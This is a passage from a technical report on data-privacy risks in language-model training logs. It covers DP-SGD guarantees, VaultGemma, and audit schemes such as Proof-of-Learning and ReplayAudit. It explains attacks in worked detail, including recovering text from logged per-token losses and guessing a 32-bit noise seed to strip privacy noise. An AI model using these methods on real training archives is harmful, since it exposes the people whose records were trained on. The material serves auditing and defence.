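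| Possible next token | Loss after "Anna" | Loss after "Anna has" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| has | **0.22** | 3.00 |
| measles | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| mumps | 2.66 | **1.05** |

The text is "Anna has mumps". The attacker ran the model once per position, whereas SipIt, the attack on stored activations, may have to run it for many candidate tokens at each position. If the log starts at the second token, the attacker also needs the first one. Many models begin every text with the same marker, so the attacker already knows that token. Otherwise, the attacker can try each token in the vocabulary and discard those that soon fail to match the log.

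In a real vocabulary, several tokens can have nearly the same loss. Because the probabilities add up to 1, no more than e^ℓ tokens can share a loss of ℓ. A loss below 0.69 always identifies the token, because the model gave that token more than half of the probability. Up to 148 tokens could share a loss of 5, and up to 22,026 could share a loss of 10.

Rounding makes ties more common. BF16, the two-byte format, has only 128 possible values between 8 and 16. If 100,000 unlikely tokens have losses spread evenly over that range, about 780 of them share each value. A four-byte number has more than eight million values in the same range, so ties would be rare. But the attacker's hardware may add numbers in a different order from the developer's and get a slightly different result. If that shifts the loss by up to 0.001 in either direction, about 25 of the unlikely tokens fit even a four-byte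 record. Dropout would cause much larger differences unless the attacker had the random seed.

These effects make surprising tokens, including many names and numbers, the hardest to recover. However, an attacker can keep all the candidates for a token and move on to the next one. Each candidate changes the model's predictions for the rest of the text, so later losses can rule out wrong ones. For example, if a later loss is 0.22, a wrong candidate remains possible only if it leads the model to give some token at that position a probability of about 80%.

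Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on logged training losses. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment with SODA, a method that recovers a hidden prompt from the logits of the model's response. The attacker, who has the model's weights, replaces each unknown token with a mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts the mixtures until the model produces the recorded logits.

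SODA recovered natural texts of up to 17 tokens. On a small model with 33 million weights, it exactly recovered 79.5% of prompts made of one to ten random tokens, compared with 19.7% for the next-best published method. Its success rate fell from 100% for three-token prompts to 13.6% for ten-token prompts. When tested on texts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal details, SODA recovered none in full but found 139 private tokens, less than 1% of the total.

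Even one number per token can reveal a good deal about a text. In the test closest to a loss log, SODA had only the highest logit for each token of the response. When prompts were up to three random tokens long, it recovered 1.6% of them from one response token and 69.0% from a hundred. Without any logits, it recovered 16.7% from a hundred tokens.

Hidden text should be easier to recover from a loss log in one respect. The log has a number for each token of the text, so an attacker can work out one token at a time, while SODA has to find the whole prompt at once. But Skapars and colleagues worked with numbers from the same software, and rounding or noise in an archive could cause errors that build up over a long text. Until someone tests this, a developer should protect per-token losses as carefully as the text. If an audit needs only one loss per document, the developer can store the average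 and discard the per-token losses.

### Scoring disclosure during training

A developer can also measure exposure from the gradients during training and then discard them. This is the purpose of gradient uniqueness (GNQ), the score that *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* proposes. It measures how much an example's gradient g stands out from the others:

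GNQ = gᵀ S⁻¹ g,  where S = Σ gₖgₖᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the other examples' gradients gₖ, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Suppose the other gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 1 to keep the numbers simple. S then has 10 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An example with the gradient (2, 0) scores 4/10 = 0.4, while one with (0, 2) scores 4/2 = 2. Both gradients have the same length, but the second scores higher because it pushes the weights in a direction in which the other gradients push them less.

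The paper proves that an example's total score over a training run limits how much the final weights can reveal about whether that example was in the training set. The proof assumes ordinary gradient descent on randomly chosen batches.

Like the curvature used in influence scores, S is too large to build for a real model. The researchers instead compare each example only with the others in its batch, so they need only the inner product of the gradients for each pair of examples. In a linear layer, this equals the inner product of the two inputs multiplied by the inner product of the two errors. For the two examples used earlier to explain gradient inversion, the inner products of the inputs and errors are −2 and 0.03, so the inner product of the gradients is −0.06. The software already has the inputs and errors in memory, so it doesn't have to compute the per-example gradients. On GPT-2,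 with batches of 16 short texts, the method increased the time for a training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds.

To test the score, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as that spaghetti grows in underwater caves. They gave the model the first 12 tokens of a sentence and checked whether it completed the rest exactly. It did so for all 20 of the highest-scoring sentences and 35 of the top 40. It completed five and nine sentences in two random selections of 20. It completed only seven of the top 20 sentences ranked by an older measure, which requires training many models with and without each sentence.

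GNQ is less suitable for hazardous data. If many documents in a batch describe the same dangerous method, their gradients point in similar directions and each document gets a low score, even though the model may learn the method well. Common knowledge gets a low score for the same reason, by design, so the model may still be able to repeat a sentence with a low score.

An archive of GNQ scores is as small as an archive of losses and would be harder for an attacker to use for testing guesses. An attacker can compute a suspected document's loss from the document and the checkpoint alone, but would also need the rest of its batch to compute its GNQ score. The scores still rank the training data by exposure, so an attacker who stole them could use them, like loss traces, to choose which records to target.

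## Differentially private training and its logs

A developer can use a score such as GNQ to find which examples a training run exposes, but the score does not protect them. Differentially private training limits the exposure in advance by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise at every step. The resulting guarantee covers only some of the records an auditor may want. Disclosing the noise seed or the batch list, both needed for an exact replay, weakens the guarantee or cancels it.

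### Epsilon and delta

The guarantee compares two training runs whose data differ in one record. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are the two datasets, and S is any set of possible results. Suppose training without Anna Berg's record would produce a certain kind of model 1% of the time. With ε = 2, adding her record can raise that probability to at most 7.4% plus delta (δ).

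Delta allows for rare results that break the epsilon limit. A procedure that published each record in full with probability delta, and otherwise withheld it, would satisfy the definition even with an epsilon of zero. With a million records and a delta of one in a million, it would publish one record on average. Developers therefore try to keep delta below one divided by the number of records.

An attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether a record was in the training set with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), according to a formula cited in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). If δ is negligible, the limit is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Many developers nevertheless treat any ε up to 10 as reasonable, because known attacks fall well short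 of this limit.

### One step of DP-SGD

Developers usually get this guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. To illustrate it, we can use the toy model from the first section, which has one weight, w = 1, a learning rate of 0.01, and two examples with gradients of −18 and 4. Suppose the developer has 200 examples, a clipping limit C of 5 and a noise multiplier σ of 2.

| Stage | What the software does | Result |
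|---|---|---|
| Sample | Includes each of the 200 examples with probability 0.01 | examples 1 and 2 |
| Clip | Shrinks any gradient longer than 5 to length 5 | −5 and 4 |
| Sum | Adds the clipped gradients | −1 |
| Add noise | Draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σC = 10, here −6 | −7 |
| Update | Subtracts 0.01 × (−7) from the weight | w = 1.07 |

Without the protection, the new weight would have been 1.14. In a real model, clipping shortens the whole gradient vector without changing its direction, and the software adds separate noise to every weight. Most versions also divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size.

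One example can change the sum by at most 5, which is half the standard deviation of the noise. The fixed noise that TIGER overcame was not scaled to the largest possible gradient.

The useful part of the sum grows with the batch size but the noise does not, so private training needs very large batches. For the same reason, McKenna and colleagues describe a training run by its noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size when C is 1.

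Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon from the sampling probability, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and delta.

### What the guarantee implies for reconstruction

An attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the training set has only two possibilities to choose between, but reconstructing the record's content usually means choosing among many more. Noise that fails to hide whether a record was used can therefore still protect its content.

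*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives a bound on how much an attacker can learn about a training record from the noisy sums. The attacker sees every noisy sum, knows all the training records except one, and has a list of candidates for the missing record. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from the noisy sum and, much as in SOMP, scores each candidate by how well its clipped gradient aligns with the remainder. The attacker then picks the candidate with the highest total score.

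A random guess among ten candidates is right 10% of the time. In one set of experiments, Hayes and colleagues kept the number of steps at 100 and varied the sampling probability, adjusting the noise to hold epsilon at 4 and delta at 0.00001.

| Sampling probability | Upper limit for any attack | Success of their attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

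The attack came close to the limit, so a much better attack is impossible in this setting. The results also show that two runs with the same epsilon can protect content to different degrees. An auditor assessing reconstruction risk therefore needs the sampling probability, the noise multiplier and the number of steps as well as epsilon.

The guarantee covers both the noisy sums and the final model, but the sums are more useful to an attacker. Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers without a list of candidates, and at large values of epsilon their reconstructions were far more accurate when they used the noisy sums than when they used only the final model. But the attack using the sums began to work only when epsilon was between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the small colour photos of CIFAR-10.

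Kulynych and colleagues put the limit in a form that also covers attribute inference and picking out individuals:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the attacker's chance of success without the model. The function f gives the lowest miss rate that a membership test can achieve when its false-positive rate equals the baseline. If the baseline is 10%, an attack's success rate can be no higher than the share of true members that the best membership test identifies at a 10% false-positive rate. Setting the noise by this formula reduced it by about 20% for the same risk, which raised accuracy on one text classification task from 52% to 70%.

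Such limits can be misleading when some records are very common. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out that the baseline depends on the most likely record. If 90% of a clinic's forms are blank, the baseline is 90% and the limit is higher still, so an attacker could reconstruct one unusual patient's form in detail without violating the limit.

Close copies can also do harm, especially with images. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, therefore calculated the smallest average error that any attack can achieve, as a share of the error from guessing the average image. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photos, the minimum was 0.51 at ε = 16, so no attack can average less than half the error of that guess. The private classifier was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the ordinary one. At ε =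 8, the minimum was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image collections they tested. These are averages over many photos, so an attacker may reconstruct some more accurately.

A safe budget also depends on how much the attacker doesn't know. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) studied private linear regression in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, using ρ, a different measure of the privacy budget. They proved that, for many kinds of data, accurate reconstruction is impossible when ρ is far below the number of dimensions in the data and feasible when ρ is far above it. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 dimensions, while an epsilon of about 8 corresponds to a ρ of about 1.

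If the data vary in only a few directions, however, the threshold drops to the number of those directions. A standard hospital letter with two unknown fields may therefore need a much stricter privacy budget than a photograph.

### VaultGemma

The largest published test of private training on language is Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights. Fine-tuning with differential privacy protects only the fine-tuning data, so Google used DP-SGD throughout pretraining, on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences.

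The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The dataset contains about 12.7 billion such sequences, so delta is close to one divided by that number. These sequences don't correspond to people or even to single documents, since the software packed short documents together and split long ones. A medical file of 5,000 tokens would occupy at least five sequences. The software could also sample the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. By the rule for groups, the guarantee for seven copies of a sequence weakens to an epsilon of 14.

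The researchers tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and continuations that differed by up to 10%. They found none for VaultGemma, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some text. This is consistent with the guarantee, but the test used only the finished model, so it provides little evidence about whether an archive of VaultGemma's training records would leak data.

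Differentially private training made the model noticeably weaker. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
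| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap to Gemma 3 is largest for general knowledge, which often depends on facts that few documents mention.

### Why more computing power may not close the gap

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT-type models with 4.5 to 778 million weights to find the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With differential privacy, the best model was typically at least ten times smaller than without it, because more of the computation had to go into large batches. Beyond a certain point, extra computation barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger epsilon.

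Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that the noise multiplier cannot be very small if the guarantee is to remain strong. For a single pass over shuffled data, split into M batches, the noise multiplier must satisfy

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

or a worst-case attacker can detect membership fairly well. With 1,000 batches the threshold is 0.27. Below it, the attacker can get both the false-positive rate and the miss rate down to about 28%. A million batches lower the threshold only to 0.19, and noise at such levels already reduced accuracy substantially in their experiments. VaultGemma's noise was well above its threshold, but meeting the threshold does not by itself make a run private.

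Ertan and van Dijk attribute this limit to the assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update. That assumption may be too pessimistic for an ordinary model release, but it holds for a thief who steals an archive containing all the noisy sums.

Private training also seems to make models invent more facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and used another model to check each claim against the real article. The table gives the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

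| Version of GPT-J | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Fine-tuning with ε = 8 taught the model nothing measurable about the AI topics. On those topics, the difference between training with ε = 16 and training without differential privacy was not statistically significant, but human checkers found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The noise flattened the model's predictions, which made wrong words more likely. The private model learned only facts that appeared several times in the training data.

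### Which logs the guarantee covers

The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes the developer publishes every noisy sum. The privacy guarantee also covers anything computed only from those sums and public information, under a rule called post-processing. A developer can therefore keep the sums and the checkpoints without using more of the privacy budget. The guarantee doesn't cover records that the software computes directly from the training data before adding noise.

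| Record | Covered by the reported epsilon? |
|---|---|
| Noisy sums for whole batches | Yes |
| Checkpoints and the optimizer's running totals | Yes, if computed only from noisy sums |
| Losses of those checkpoints on public test data | Yes |
| Per-example gradients, clipped or not | No |
| Batch sums before noise | No |
| Losses and activations for training examples | No |
| Gradient lengths and the number of clipped gradients | No, unless the developer adds noise to them |
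| Noise seed and batch list | No |

A developer could train a model with a very strict epsilon and still leak whole documents through the activation log. Adding noise to the log afterwards rarely fixes this, because noise strong enough to protect the activations usually makes them useless.

Gradient lengths are easier to protect. Developers often log them to choose the clipping limit, and in the toy model the largest length in the batch, 18, comes directly from one example. It is safer to log the number of clipped gradients, because one example can change that count by at most 1. In a batch of 1,000, the count is still informative if the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to it at every step. For a run with the noise multiplier of 2 used above, logging this noisy count increases the privacy loss by less than 1%, according to the formula for secret batches given below.

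Even a noisy sum can fall outside the privacy guarantee if it covers only part of a batch. VaultGemma's software processed each batch in 64 parts and added some of the noise to each part. If the shares were equal, the noise in each part had one eighth of the total noise's standard deviation. Each example appears in only one part, so for someone with a log of the partial sums, the noise multiplier would be about 0.08 instead of 0.61. The developer can avoid this by logging the sum only after combining the parts.

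### The noise seed

An auditor needs the random seed behind the noise to replay a private training step exactly, just as for dropout. Anyone who has that seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. In the toy model, subtracting the noise, −6, from the recorded sum, −7, gives the clean sum, −1. An attacker who also knows the second example's gradient, 4, can work out that the first example's clipped gradient was −5.

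Anyone with the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it from the archived sums, leaving the clipped gradients summed over each batch. In many programs the same seed also determines which examples go into each batch, so storing it can reveal both the noise and the batches.

Leaving the seed out of the archive may not be enough if an attacker can guess it. Even if the developer avoids a default seed, a 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, and an attacker can test each by subtracting the noise it generates from the recorded numbers. With a noise multiplier of 2, a batch of 1,000 and a billion weights, the noise on each weight is typically 2C, where C is the clipping norm, while the clean sum is at most about 0.03C per weight. Subtracting the right seed's noise would therefore leave values close to zero, which the attacker could recognize from a handful of weights.

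*Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that passing statistical tests for randomness does not make a generator suitable for privacy. The digits of π pass such tests, yet anyone can calculate them. A developer needs a cryptographically secure generator and a seed too long to guess. An attacker cannot predict such a generator's next output from its earlier output.

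An auditor can still test the noise without the seed. The auditor recomputes the clean sum from the training data, the batch and the checkpoint, then subtracts it from the recorded sum. The remaining values should follow a bell curve with standard deviation σC. A million weights are enough to measure that standard deviation to within about 0.1%. But the test requires the batch list, and it cannot distinguish unpredictable noise from predictable noise with the same distribution.

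### The batch list

DP-SGD protects training examples partly by hiding which steps used each one. A list of the examples in each batch removes that part of the protection. If the list contains names or document titles, it also directly reveals who or what was in the training data, so we assume here that it contains only meaningless record numbers.

In a run of T = 1,000 steps with a sampling probability p of 0.01 and a noise multiplier σ of 2, each example appears in ten batches on average. An attacker who knows all the other records wants to test whether a certain example was in the training set. The attacker subtracts the other gradients from a noisy sum and measures the remainder along the example's gradient, in units of C. In the worst case, the result comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 2, centred on 1 if the batch contained the example and on 0 if it didn't.

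Gaussian differential privacy describes the privacy of the whole run with a single number, μ. The run reveals no more about whether a given example was in the training set than one draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on μ if the example was in the set and on 0 otherwise.

With the batch list, the attacker can ignore 990 of the steps and average the ten that matter. The average of k such numbers has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so the two centres are this many standard deviations apart:

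μ = √k / σ = √10 / 2 = 1.58

Without the list, the attacker has to consider every step. The evidence from one step is the ratio 1 − p + p·r, where r is the height of the bell curve centred on 1 divided by the height of the one centred on 0. If the example was not in the training set, r has an average of 1 and a variance of e^(1/σ²) − 1. The variance of the whole ratio is therefore p²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). When every ratio stays close to 1, these variances add up to μ² over the run, which gives

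μ = p · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = 0.01 × √(1,000 × 0.284) = 0.17

Both results agree with the literature. In *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), Bu, Dong and colleagues give the formula for secret batches as an approximation for many steps, and state that the batch "is not released". They combine steps by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives 1/σ for a single noisy step. By the combining rule, ten steps of 1/2 yield 1.58.

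The table shows what the change means for an attacker. The last three rows are upper limits.

| | Secret batches | Known batches, ten uses |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.17 | 1.58 |
| Epsilon at δ = 0.00001 | about 0.6 | about 7.5 |
| True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.17% | 6.6% |
| Chance of picking the right record from 10 | 13% | 62% |
| Chance of picking the right letter from 500,000 | 0.0004% | 0.12% |

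Bourne and Allison's method, which measures leakage in bits, leads to the same conclusion. The noisy sums reveal at most about 0.02 bits about the example if the batches are secret, and 1.8 bits if they are known.

An example that appeared in 20 batches would have a μ of 2.24. The change is larger still for VaultGemma, because its noise multiplier was low and its privacy guarantee depended heavily on keeping the sampling secret. Each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch and was used about four times on average. For a sequence used four times, publishing the noisy sums and the batch list would raise epsilon from 2 to about 25.

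An auditor who only wants to know whether forbidden data were used may not need the contents of each batch. The developer can provide a list of the data records used in training, without the steps that used them. This list is still sensitive because it reveals membership in the training set, but it keeps the timing secret.

### What an auditor can still check

The simplest check is to repeat the privacy accounting. The auditor enters the sampling probability, noise multiplier, number of steps and delta into a privacy accountant and compares the result with the claimed epsilon. None of these numbers reveals a training example, provided the developer fixed them in advance.

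An epsilon can be calculated correctly from wrong assumptions. Ertan and van Dijk note that most practical implementations shuffle the data and cut it into batches, but the reported epsilon is calculated for independent random sampling, which gives stronger protection. VaultGemma's software did sample each batch at random, with a correction for keeping the batches the same size. The auditor should also check whether the guarantee protects a sequence, a document or a person. The US standards agency NIST lists such pitfalls, which it calls privacy hazards, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025).

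The calculated epsilon also depends on the formula. The approximation for secret batches works when every step reveals very little, but fails at low noise. For VaultGemma, it gives a μ of 0.05, equivalent to an epsilon of about 0.3, but the correct epsilon is 2.0. An auditor needs a numerical accountant for a run like this.

Auditors can also test privacy by attacking the model. Older methods require training many models with and without a chosen example, while newer ones need only one training run. The auditor prepares a set of made-up records, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one, and later tries to guess the results from the model. With ε = 2 and a negligible delta, no attacker can be right more than 88% of the time on average. An auditor who guesses 97 out of 100 correctly has strong evidence against the claimed ε. The developer has to keep the list of coin tosses, but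 it contains nothing about real people.

If nobody planned such a test before training, the auditor can compare known training documents with outside ones. The two groups may differ in date or style, which the auditor could mistake for leakage. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* corrects the attack's guesses for these differences by estimating, from content alone, how likely each document is to be in the training set.

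All these tests can disprove a privacy claim, but passing them does not prove it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that, if digital signatures are secure, a dishonest developer can build a training program that looks differentially private to anyone who queries it afterwards but outputs the training data to whoever knows a secret trigger. To rule this out, the auditor has to verify the training process.

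Cryptographic proofs can verify differentially private training without showing the auditor any data. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes one such system, Confidential-DPproof, in which the developer proves that a model was trained using DP-SGD with the promised privacy guarantee. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), such proofs can make training more than 1,000 times slower even for a model with 10 million weights. For a class of simpler, convex problems, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* presents a method whose proofs take less computation to check than the fastest known training algorithm takes to run.

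Ge and colleagues use trusted hardware instead. Their system keeps the model's weights, the noise generator and its random numbers in an enclave, a protected part of the processor where outsiders can verify which program runs. This resolves the conflict over the seed, because the enclave can certify the noise without releasing the seed to the auditor or the developer.

Training entirely inside the enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training of language models. The researchers therefore let normal graphics processors compute, clip and add up the gradients, and had the enclave recompute a randomly chosen subset of the results. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time.

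A developer who falsifies many steps is very likely to be caught. If the enclave rechecked 10% of steps, it would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing all of 50 false ones. In the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried, falsifying fewer than 50 steps improved accuracy little or not at all and did not measurably increase the leakage of membership, though they do not claim to have tried every attack.

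The enclave also has to tolerate small differences, because it rounds numbers differently from the graphics processors. A developer could hide small changes within that tolerance at every step, so the system keeps a running total of the differences it finds and limits that total.

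## Sealed checkpoints and replay in place of stored gradients

An auditor who has the checkpoint, the batch and the training settings can recompute a gradient, so the developer doesn't have to store it. But the auditor needs proof that the developer hasn't altered these inputs since training. Hashes can provide this proof, because changing the inputs would change their hashes.

### Hash trees and Proof-of-Learning

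*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) described an early version of this method for Germany's information security agency. The developer hashes the training data, the settings, the batch lists and a series of checkpoints, combines the hashes step by step into a single root hash, and signs it. The verifier later picks a few stretches between checkpoints and repeats the training there. The developer has to disclose only the data for those stretches.

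Berghoff states that the intermediate hashes leak nothing about the rest of the data. That is a fair assumption for hashes that combine many items, but a plain hash of one standard hospital letter would let the verifier test guesses about the letter's contents. Fraud can also escape spot checks. If five of 2,500 stretches of training are false and the verifier checks 50, there is about a 90% chance that it misses all five.

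In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, a similar scheme for settling disputes over who trained a model. The trainer saves the settings, the order of the data and a checkpoint every k steps. The verifier reruns some of the segments and accepts each one if

‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where Wᵢ₊ₖ is the saved checkpoint, W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the verifier's result and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because two runs on ordinary hardware drift apart slightly. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that pass. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLO*, also object that the verifier has to see the training data.

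*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea for governments that want to check whether large training runs follow agreed rules. Each chip occasionally hashes the part of the model in its memory, and an inspector collects the hash. The developer must then account for the hash with a training transcript, which consists of the data, settings and checkpoints. At first the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript. The developer later supplies the transcript itself inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Only the results of the checks leave the cluster.

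Shavit left open how to prove that a transcript is genuine. A government with something to hide might spend more on forging a transcript than it spent on the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem, which it calls Proof-of-Training-Data. Its protocol gives the verifier the full transcript, but the paper mentions disclosing only hashes as a possible refinement.

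To make forgery harder, the developer has to hash every training example and derive the random seed from the hashes. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and changing a single example changes both. The developer therefore cannot craft an example to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen step.

Choi and colleagues also found a way to test whether a checkpoint matches its data. A model does unusually well on texts it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier therefore compares the model's losses on a sample of the declared texts before and after the stretch of training that supposedly used them. Testing 1% of the texts takes only about 1.3% as much computation as training the model. The test exposed invented checkpoints and transcripts spliced together from two runs. It cannot find texts that the developer never declared,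 and replay can find them only if the verifier happens to choose the right stretch, so Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor.

### How ReplayAudit works

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, built and tested a system for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Their experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The audit has five stages:

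1. Before training, the two parties fix the settings, a hash of the dataset and the rule for choosing which steps to check.
2. At every step, the provider records the loss, the size of the weight change, the learning rate, and hashes of the batch and of the model's state before and after. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can replace a record without breaking the chain. Every five steps, the provider saves a complete checkpoint.
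3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by handing over the final hashes.
4. A public source of random numbers, which neither party controls, then issues a new value, and this determines the steps to check.
5. For each chosen step, the provider opens the last checkpoint before it and the batches since then. The auditor reruns those steps and compares the results with the sealed records.

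Stage 3 must come before stage 4, because a provider who knew the chosen steps before sealing the records could do honest work on those steps and falsify the others. The working prototype drew its random numbers locally, so it did not test drawing them from the public source.

In one trial, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three deviations: a false loss at step 19, a false weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The audit selected ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth, step 35, failed because the recorded weight change was zero while the replay produced 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

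### The chance of catching a false step

If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose five of 200 steps are false and the auditor checks ten. All five must then be among the 190 unchecked steps to escape, which has a probability of 190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196, or 77.2%. The chance of selecting one is therefore 22.8%. The real chance of detection is higher, because the replay also covers the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step.

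By Xia and colleagues' calculation, a provider who has a 22.8% chance of being caught and cares only about the expected payoff will cheat unless the penalty is more than 3.4 times the gain. A 90% chance of selecting at least one of the five false steps requires 74 checks. If only one step is false, the same chance requires 180. Long runs are easier to audit if the provider falsifies a fixed share of the steps. When that share is 2.5%, about 91 checks give a 90% chance of selecting a false step, however long the run is.

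Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds with telemetry, the losses and weight changes that the provider reports. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers look and makes most of its checks among the top 15%. In three runs of 200 steps, each with five steps at four times the agreed learning rate, the top 15% included nine of the 15 false steps. In three runs with skipped updates, it included one of 15, while a random ranking would have included about two.

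They then measured the time for complete audits of a smaller model, choosing enough checks for a 90% chance of selecting a false step.

| False steps in a run of 100 | Checks, random | Checks, ranked | Time, random | Time, ranked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a raised learning rate | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| 10 with a raised learning rate | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
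| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

A real auditor could not have chosen these numbers of checks, because calculating them requires knowing how many steps are false and where they rank. The provider also writes the telemetry, so it could disguise the false steps. When the researchers replaced the numbers at those steps with inconspicuous ones, checks chosen by the ranking found none of them, and the auditor needed 92 checks, compared with 74 under random selection. Replaying any of those steps would still expose the false numbers, so an auditor who suspects deliberate fraud should rely mainly on random checks.

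In another of the paper's measurements, training a model of this size for 100 steps took about 88 seconds, so most of the audits took longer than the training they checked.

### Exact replay

ReplayAudit requires an exact match, because a cheater could hide small changes within any tolerance. The provider therefore has to train with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit.

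Exact arithmetic slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts, while hashing and saving the records added less than 1%. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. For verifiers without such hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to retrain a chosen stretch and save checkpoints closer together, then repeating this on ever shorter stretches until one is short enough for the verifier to rerun.

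A successful replay shows that the checked steps match the sealed records. A provider who declares a poisoned dataset and trains on it as declared will still pass. A provider could also pass while training a second, undeclared model, which Shavit's chip logs are meant to detect.

### What the auditor sees

Xia and colleagues list what their system discloses.

| Material | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
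| Settings | Everything |
| Batches | The full text for every replayed step |
| Checkpoints | The complete state at the start of every replayed stretch |
| Losses and sizes of weight changes | The values for all steps, replayed or not |
| Hashes of the records | All of them; they hide their contents only if the provider mixes in secret random numbers, which the prototype did not do |

In the paper's setting, the client supplied the data, so opening a batch to the client reveals nothing new. But a regulator who audits a developer this way would read other people's records. By the paper's estimate, ten checks in a run of 200 steps require replaying about 28 steps. With 32 texts per batch, the auditor would read about 900 of the 6,400 texts, or somewhat more when the system also replays an earlier stretch. The losses and weight changes cover the whole run, but only as one number per batch.

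With the checkpoints and the data, an auditor can also trace influence without a gradient store. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does this for public models by recomputing each example's gradient at the last checkpoint before the model used it. The method then estimates how far the example moved the weights toward their final values:

influence ≈ 2Δ · (θ* − θ_c) − Δ · (θ_c′ − θ_c)

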